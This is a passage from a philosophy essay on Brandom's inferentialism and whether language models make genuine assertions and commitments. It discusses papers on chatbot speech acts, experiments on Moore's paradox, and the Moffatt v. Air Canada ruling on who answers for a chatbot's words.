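Roden's other argument, which applies Hattiangadi's objection about norms to a doorkeeper, is more troublesome. Opening the door for someone with a ticket fits many rules, even a rule that nobody may enter, if the doorkeeper has misapplied it. Likewise, two observers could agree on everything a group of machines had done but disagree about whether the machines were following norms or merely behaving regularly. On Brandom's view, the observers can settle this only if they themselves keep score on the machines. The fourth step of the neutrality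 argument therefore needs a qualification, because finding out whether machines meet the conditions requires both observing them and deciding whether to count them among those one calls "we".

### Sanctions and living things

Participants also have to be answerable for what they claim, and this might favour living things. A beating can't punish a machine that feels nothing. Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". If being answerable requires caring what happens to oneself, the third step of the neutrality argument is false, because the conditions for participating include feeling.

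Brandom's distinction between external and internal sanctions provides most of an answer, because a machine can suffer an internal sanction, losing the standing to have others rely on its claims, as easily as a person can. Brandom can't require a speaker to mind the loss, since that would also exclude people who don't care whether anyone believes them.

The loss must still make some difference to what the speaker does. Passengers can stop trusting the station screen, but it will go on displaying the same message. An answerable machine would have to register a challenge to a claim, then defend the claim or stop using it as a premise. It would also need some record of what it had said, because it could not answer for claims it had lost all trace of. These requirements concern behaviour and memory, which don't depend on being alive.

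A critic can apply the objection to the practice as a whole instead of the single speaker. Ben relies on what he hears about trains because he wants to get home. If no participant needed or wanted anything, false claims would matter no more to them than true ones, and it is hard to see what it would mean for them to rely on a claim. Brandom's later account of the simplest kind of mistake starts from an animal's hunger. This suggests that a practice of giving reasons needs some participants who need or want something, but not that all of them must.

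Even the weaker requirement doesn't necessarily favour living things over machines. A machine with practical commitments would have aims, and a false claim could cause it to fail to achieve them. The critic will answer that a machine could fail to achieve an aim without minding the failure. Brandom's conditions can't settle that disagreement, because he defines commitment and entitlement without reference to what matters to anyone.

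## Language models and the practice of giving reasons, 2023 to 2026

Language models can hold a long conversation on whatever their users choose, which no program could do when Brandom discussed machines in 2007. A *language model* is a neural network that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and then usually train further on people's ratings of its answers. If someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude when the last train leaves, it will answer. If the user doubts the answer, the chatbot will offer a reason, and if the user points to a timetable, it will often take the answer back.

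This looks much like the practice Brandom described, yet philosophers who start from his account have reached opposite conclusions about it. They disagree partly because some ask whether the chatbot's sentences have meaning and others ask whether the chatbot is committed to them.

### Meaningful sentences without a committed speaker

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory is a better guide to language models than its rivals. The usual theory is *distributional semantics*, according to which a word's meaning depends on the words that tend to occur near it. "Tea" and "coffee", for example, have similar meanings because both turn up near "cup" and "drink". Arai and Tsugawa think this theory explains too little about what meaning is. A theory like Grice's would require finding out whether a model has intentions, but they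 think one can apply Brandom's without deciding whether the model has a mind.

They also reject theories based on truth conditions, because these would imply that language models produce text without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. This won't persuade a sceptic, who already thinks the text has no meaning.

Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory fits the way the networks behind language models work. Such a network handles each word through its relations to the other words in the text, with no separate link between the word and a thing. Brandom explains meaning by inference, substitution and *anaphora*, the use of words such as "it" to refer back to something mentioned earlier. Arai and Tsugawa use all three to analyse language models. They admit that the fit is imperfect, since the network processes long lists of numbers and not sentences.

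Brandom's theory also requires norms, and Arai and Tsugawa look for these in a common form of further training. People rank several answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. The language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly, without departing too far from its earlier behaviour.

These scores are external sanctions, like the beatings for entering the hut without a leaf. They explain why a model tends to give answers people approve of, but giving a model a tendency is different from holding it to a claim. Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus. Brandom could not accept this as an account of truth, since he insists that everyone could agree that whales are fish and still be wrong.

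The argument does support the claim that a chatbot's sentences have inferential roles. Brandom (2025), in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, describes content as the role sentences play as premises and conclusions of implications. "The last train leaves at eleven" has that role in English whoever or whatever produces it, so the message on the station screen had it too, even though the screen wasn't committed to anything. Poibeau makes a related point about reference in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*. A model may succeed in referring to something and still produce false or unstable claims about it, so Poibeau turns to assertion, commitment and accountability instead.

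### Conforming to a pattern

The paper *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, whose title borrows a phrase from Sellars, argues that language models don't understand language at all. Mirco Sambrotta (2026) sets out and develops this five-step argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*.

1. A sentence gets its content from a practice in which people treat one another as committed and entitled.
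2. To understand the sentence is therefore to take part in that practice, where others can challenge and correct what one says.
3. Following a rule is different from merely behaving as the rule requires.
4. Training gives a language model statistical regularities about which words go with which.
5. So its answers conform to the norms of inference, but the model isn't following those norms.

The third step comes from Brandom's argument against regularism, but the fifth doesn't follow from it. The argument shows that a regularity isn't enough to make a norm, but a creature with regular habits could still be bound by one. A neuroscientist could describe how a child learns to talk as changes in the connections between neurons, without mentioning norms, and the child would still be bound by them. Brandom's account doesn't specify what mechanism a participant must have, so describing something's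 mechanism can't show that it isn't a participant.

Sambrotta's comparison with children is more convincing because it concerns how other people treat the learner. When Ana tells a child "No, that's a cat", she takes the child to have made a claim and expects the child to correct it. Someone who trains a chatbot by choosing between two answers need not be holding anyone to a claim. But once a chatbot is in use, people challenge it much as they challenge each other, and Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted.

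He calls these responses simulations. He considers three other descriptions of what a chatbot does:

- It asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. He objects that there is usually nobody in particular on whose behalf it speaks.
- It makes *proto-assertions*, like a child who is still learning to talk. He replies that a child has an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, whereas a model responds to norms of a different kind, about which words occur together.
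- Its users are playing a game of make-believe, the view that Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends. They treat its output as though someone had asserted it, as children treat a cardboard box as a ship.

Sambrotta finds the third description most helpful and proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for utterances that have the form of an assertion but commit nobody. His reply about proto-assertions is too quick, because if a model came to do what people expect of a speaker, as a child gradually does, its unusual starting point wouldn't matter to Brandom. The make-believe account also has a difficulty, since someone who buys a ticket on a chatbot's advice isn't pretending. Mallory connects the account with the study of scientific instruments, which may be a better comparison because people rely on a thermometer without thinking that it has claimed anything.

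In an earlier article, *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) excluded language models for a different reason. On this account, people must be able to hold a language user responsible, which requires that it can learn from sanctions. Machines can't appreciate punishment or reward, so people can't hold them responsible. This argument depends on external sanctions, whereas Brandom's basic penalty is internal and doesn't have to hurt.

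Ryan Simonelli's 2026 article "Sapience without Sentience" takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta cites it for the proposal that something could have concepts without being able to feel, which Brandom's conditions allow. Sambrotta later holds that language models lack more than sentience, because they can't occupy any normative status.

### Does a speaker need purposes of its own?

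A Kantian argument for excluding language models from the practice of giving and asking for reasons is that speaking is an action, and acting requires intentions. A language model has no intentions, so it doesn't speak, however good its sentences are.

The argument rests on a contrast between a fault and a deliberate wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for advice on hunting deer and gets advice that could never work. The hunter could wonder whether a person who gave this advice was ignorant or wanted to protect the deer. The second explanation would make sense for a chatbot only if protecting deer were its own goal, rather than one its developers had built in. Kant distinguished organisms, which maintain themselves, from mechanisms such as watches, which have only the purposes their makers gave them, and the argument counts language models as mechanisms.

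Brandom can't accept deciding whether a model has intentions before deciding whether it speaks, because for him only something that can make claims can have intentions. He also doesn't require that a goal originate with whoever has it. An employee who wears a necktie because the bank requires it is still acting intentionally. One could reply that the employee could refuse and the model could not. That may be a good reason to deny that a model is free, but Brandom's conditions for making a claim don't include this kind of freedom.

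### All the norms on one side

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes a middle position. Communication between people and language models is real, because people interpret the model's output and use it in what they say and do next. But all the normative activity is on the human side. Fenoglio gives three conditions, which one can apply to Ben's question about the train:

- Ben decides whether the answer is correct. The model doesn't enforce any standard.
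- If the answer is wrong, the people who used or supplied it are accountable.
- The answer has no standing until a person takes it up. If nobody reads it, it counts for nothing.

Fenoglio holds that better models would not change this, because having a commitment depends on position, not ability. Someone may know more law than any judge and still have no authority to decide a case. Similarly, no test of a model's behaviour could show that it has undertaken a commitment. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

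The comparison with judges shows both the appeal of this view and its flaw, which is that nobody appoints speakers the way a government appoints judges. In Brandom's account, people become speakers because others treat them as making claims and they respond in the right ways. When Ben writes "You told me earlier that it left at eleven", he attributes a commitment to the chatbot. Fenoglio would call this a mistake, but to show that, one would have to point to something the chatbot fails to do when people hold it to its answers, which makes its behaviour relevant again.

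The third condition is also doubtful when programs act on one another's messages. One program might reserve a seat because another reported that it was free, before any person had read either message. Fenoglio discusses research in which interacting models settle on shared conventions, and replies that these conventions become norms only if people take them up at some stage. Brandom would need a further argument for that, since the claims of Ana's islanders counted without a visitor's approval.

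The two sides therefore disagree about whether it is enough that people treat a model as answerable and that the model responds as an answerable speaker would. If it is, how models respond to challenges matters a great deal. Otherwise, those who would exclude models from the practice have to say what else is missing without appealing to the machine's mechanism or feelings, since neither is among Brandom's conditions.

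Some philosophers would include language models in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, but only partially. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* makes a pragmatist case for this, beginning with a model that answers that Paris is the capital of France. The title of Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* states the view of the philosopher Pete Wolfendale.

### An answer under challenge

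In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tests how a model responds by keeping score on a single conversation. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" He then challenged its answer twice, first by asking it to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and the "commodification of intimacy", and then by stipulating that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health.

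| Stage | What the answer added | What happened to the earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships. AI companions give "genuine comfort" but carry real risks. Governments should regulate them, not ban them. | (none yet) |
| After the first challenge | Dependency can damage users' ability to form real relationships. Manipulative targeting exploits loneliness, and it is troubling that companies profit from emotional bonds. | All of them stayed. The answer added that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. |
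| After the second challenge | A ban becomes easier to defend if the harm is severe and widespread. | The conclusion became conditional. The claim about comfort came under pressure, but the model never plainly withdrew it. |

Muhammad finds both responses inadequate. If companies manipulate lonely users, it is less clear that those users are choosing freely, but the model's second answer neither revised its claim about freedom of choice nor explained why exploitation calls for regulation instead of a ban. The third answer acknowledged a "significant tension" and described how new evidence would affect the model's earlier position, but mostly treated that evidence as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing a revision than at making one.

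The criticism of the second answer is fair, but the third answer was better than he allows. Someone asked to suppose that a study found something hasn't learned that it did, so "if the data showed this, I would change my mind" is often the right reply. The supposed finding also doesn't strictly contradict the claim about comfort, since whisky can comfort a lonely person and still make the loneliness worse over time. But given that finding, the model could no longer use comfort as a strong reason against a ban, and it did weaken its conclusion accordingly.

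Muhammad considers the objection that many people would do no better. He replies that a person's lapse happens within a practice that can repair it, since others can remind people what they said and expect them to stick to their corrections. He thinks nothing binds Claude in this way, because readers supply most of the continuity between its answers. This is his strongest point, but the three prompts don't test it. All three answers came from one exchange, so they can't show whether the model would stand by its correction a week later.

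### Robin and the side gate

One conversation with one model is little evidence about language models in general. Piwek (2024) also proposed using the game of giving and asking for reasons to judge how far chatbots are speakers, and reported that they had trouble with commitments and consistency. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of *epistemic stability* based on the same idea. For example, anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is committed to Paris being in France and to France being a sovereign country. A model is unstable if its outputs include the first claim and a denial of one of the others.

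The most detailed results concern Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models, each with and without a reasoning mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers took 200 simple statements and made three sentences from each:

- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
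- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, accepting the second most often, then Moore's, then the third. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't make the models more willing to accept it.

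The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin reads out the worksheet's sentence, "The side gate is closed", and adds "but I don't believe that." The remark is sensible here because Robin isn't asserting the first half. They also used the same classroom for a sentence whose first half wasn't on the worksheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that."

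| Change in acceptance when Robin is reading aloud (percentage points) | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Moore's sentence, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |

Most of the models distinguished asserting a sentence from merely reading it out. In Brandom's terms, they attributed a commitment to Robin in the first case but not the second, which is part of what a scorekeeper has to do.

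The last experiment tested whether the models' judgments about what other speakers might say matched what they would say themselves. Suppose Robin has good evidence that the gate is closed but stubbornly believes that it's open. When asked what they would say in Robin's position, the models chose "The side gate is not closed", following Robin's belief and ignoring the evidence. But when asked who might say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they included a speaker in Robin's position, although they would not have said it there themselves. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning.

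Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. The mismatch supports this but isn't decisive, because people also understand remarks they would never make, and a student who has just attended a lecture on Moore might reason from the textbook too. The experiments also leave out the case that matters most to Brandom, since the models were judging Robin and not their own statements. A model could judge Robin perfectly without treating its own last answer as something it has to stand by.

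Results of this kind are evidence about whether a model has the abilities that Brandom requires of a participant, such as telling what follows from a claim and keeping other people's commitments apart from one's own. A model without these abilities couldn't take part, whatever anyone thought of it. But the results can't settle whether a model has commitments. An inconsistent model may still have them, just as Ben was committed both to Wulf's being a dog and to his being a cat. If it had none, it would have nothing to be inconsistent about. Nor is consistency enough to show that a model has commitments, since a railway's database of departure times may never contradict itself.

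Brandom requires an agent with intentions to do reliably what it has acknowledged a commitment to do. One could test a model for this by asking how it would act in some situation, later putting it in that situation without a reminder, and counting how often its action matches its answer. Fenoglio reviews research in which models show some ability to predict their own behaviour, and replies that an accurate report about oneself isn't a commitment. Brandom's distinction between "I will", which predicts, and "I shall", which states an intention, supports this reply. A smoker may correctly predict that he will light another cigarette tonight without having undertaken to do so. To tell whether a model is doing more than predicting, one would have to see whether it treats a failure to do what it said as something to correct.

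### Who answers for a chatbot's words

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction afterwards. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

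UABDivulga (2025), a research magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but maintained that the chatbot was responsible for them. The tribunal rejected this argument. It also saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of the website against another, so in effect it treated Moffatt as entitled by default to rely on the chatbot's answer. The chatbot may well have been simpler than today's language models, but the ruling did not depend on how it worked.

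The ruling settles who must pay, not necessarily who made the claim. If an employee had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline might still have had to pay, but the employee would also have made a claim and could have been asked to defend it. So the airline's liability doesn't prove that its chatbot had no commitment of its own. The airline's defence was weak for the more practical reason that the chatbot had no money and could only have given Moffatt more text.

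Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we can't close the responsibility gap by treating a chatbot as someone's representative. Assertions and promises always create commitments that the speaker owes to particular people. When a chatbot produces an assertion, responsibility for it seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Löhr therefore thinks that either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility.

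Brandom's account handles a case like Moffatt's more easily. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website entitles others to treat the airline as committed to what the chatbot tells passengers about fares, just as a recruit who takes the queen's shilling entitles others to treat him as committed to serving. This holds even if nobody at the airline had thought of the particular sentence.

This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose Ben asks one whether Hegel read Adam Smith. The company that runs it warns users to check its answers, and nobody expects the company to defend a view about Hegel. Löhr's gap is real here. If Ben repeats the answer to Carl, Ben takes on a commitment, but he can't pass Carl's doubts on to the chatbot as he passed them on to Ann. Carl might ask it the same question and get a different answer. Ben has to vouch for the chatbot's reliability himself,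 as he would for a thermometer's. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes the danger of forgetting this. When the claims in a text are stronger than their support justifies, readers use them as premises, and nobody is ever held to account for the conclusions.

If the chatbot does have commitments of its own, it isn't obvious what "the chatbot" refers to. Suppose the same model, in separate conversations, tells Ana that the last train leaves at eleven and Ben that it leaves at half past ten. If the commitments belong to the model, it has contradicted itself and is entitled to neither answer. But if neither conversation has a record of the other, nothing in either could reveal the conflict. If the commitments belong to each conversation instead, there is no contradiction, but they end when the conversation does. A stranger on the platform who told Ben the wrong time would still be answerable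 for it if they met again the next day, but if Ben opens a new conversation with the chatbot, he may find nothing there that is answerable for what the earlier one told him.

Memory would remove part of this difficulty. An airline could give its chatbot a permanent record of what it had told each passenger, and let it honour or correct those answers. A passenger could then hold the chatbot to what it had told them a month before. If the chatbot made too many mistakes, the airline could withdraw its permission to quote fares, so the chatbot would have a standing that it could lose. This is close to the kind of institutional position that Fenoglio leaves open, although the airline would still have to pay any damages.
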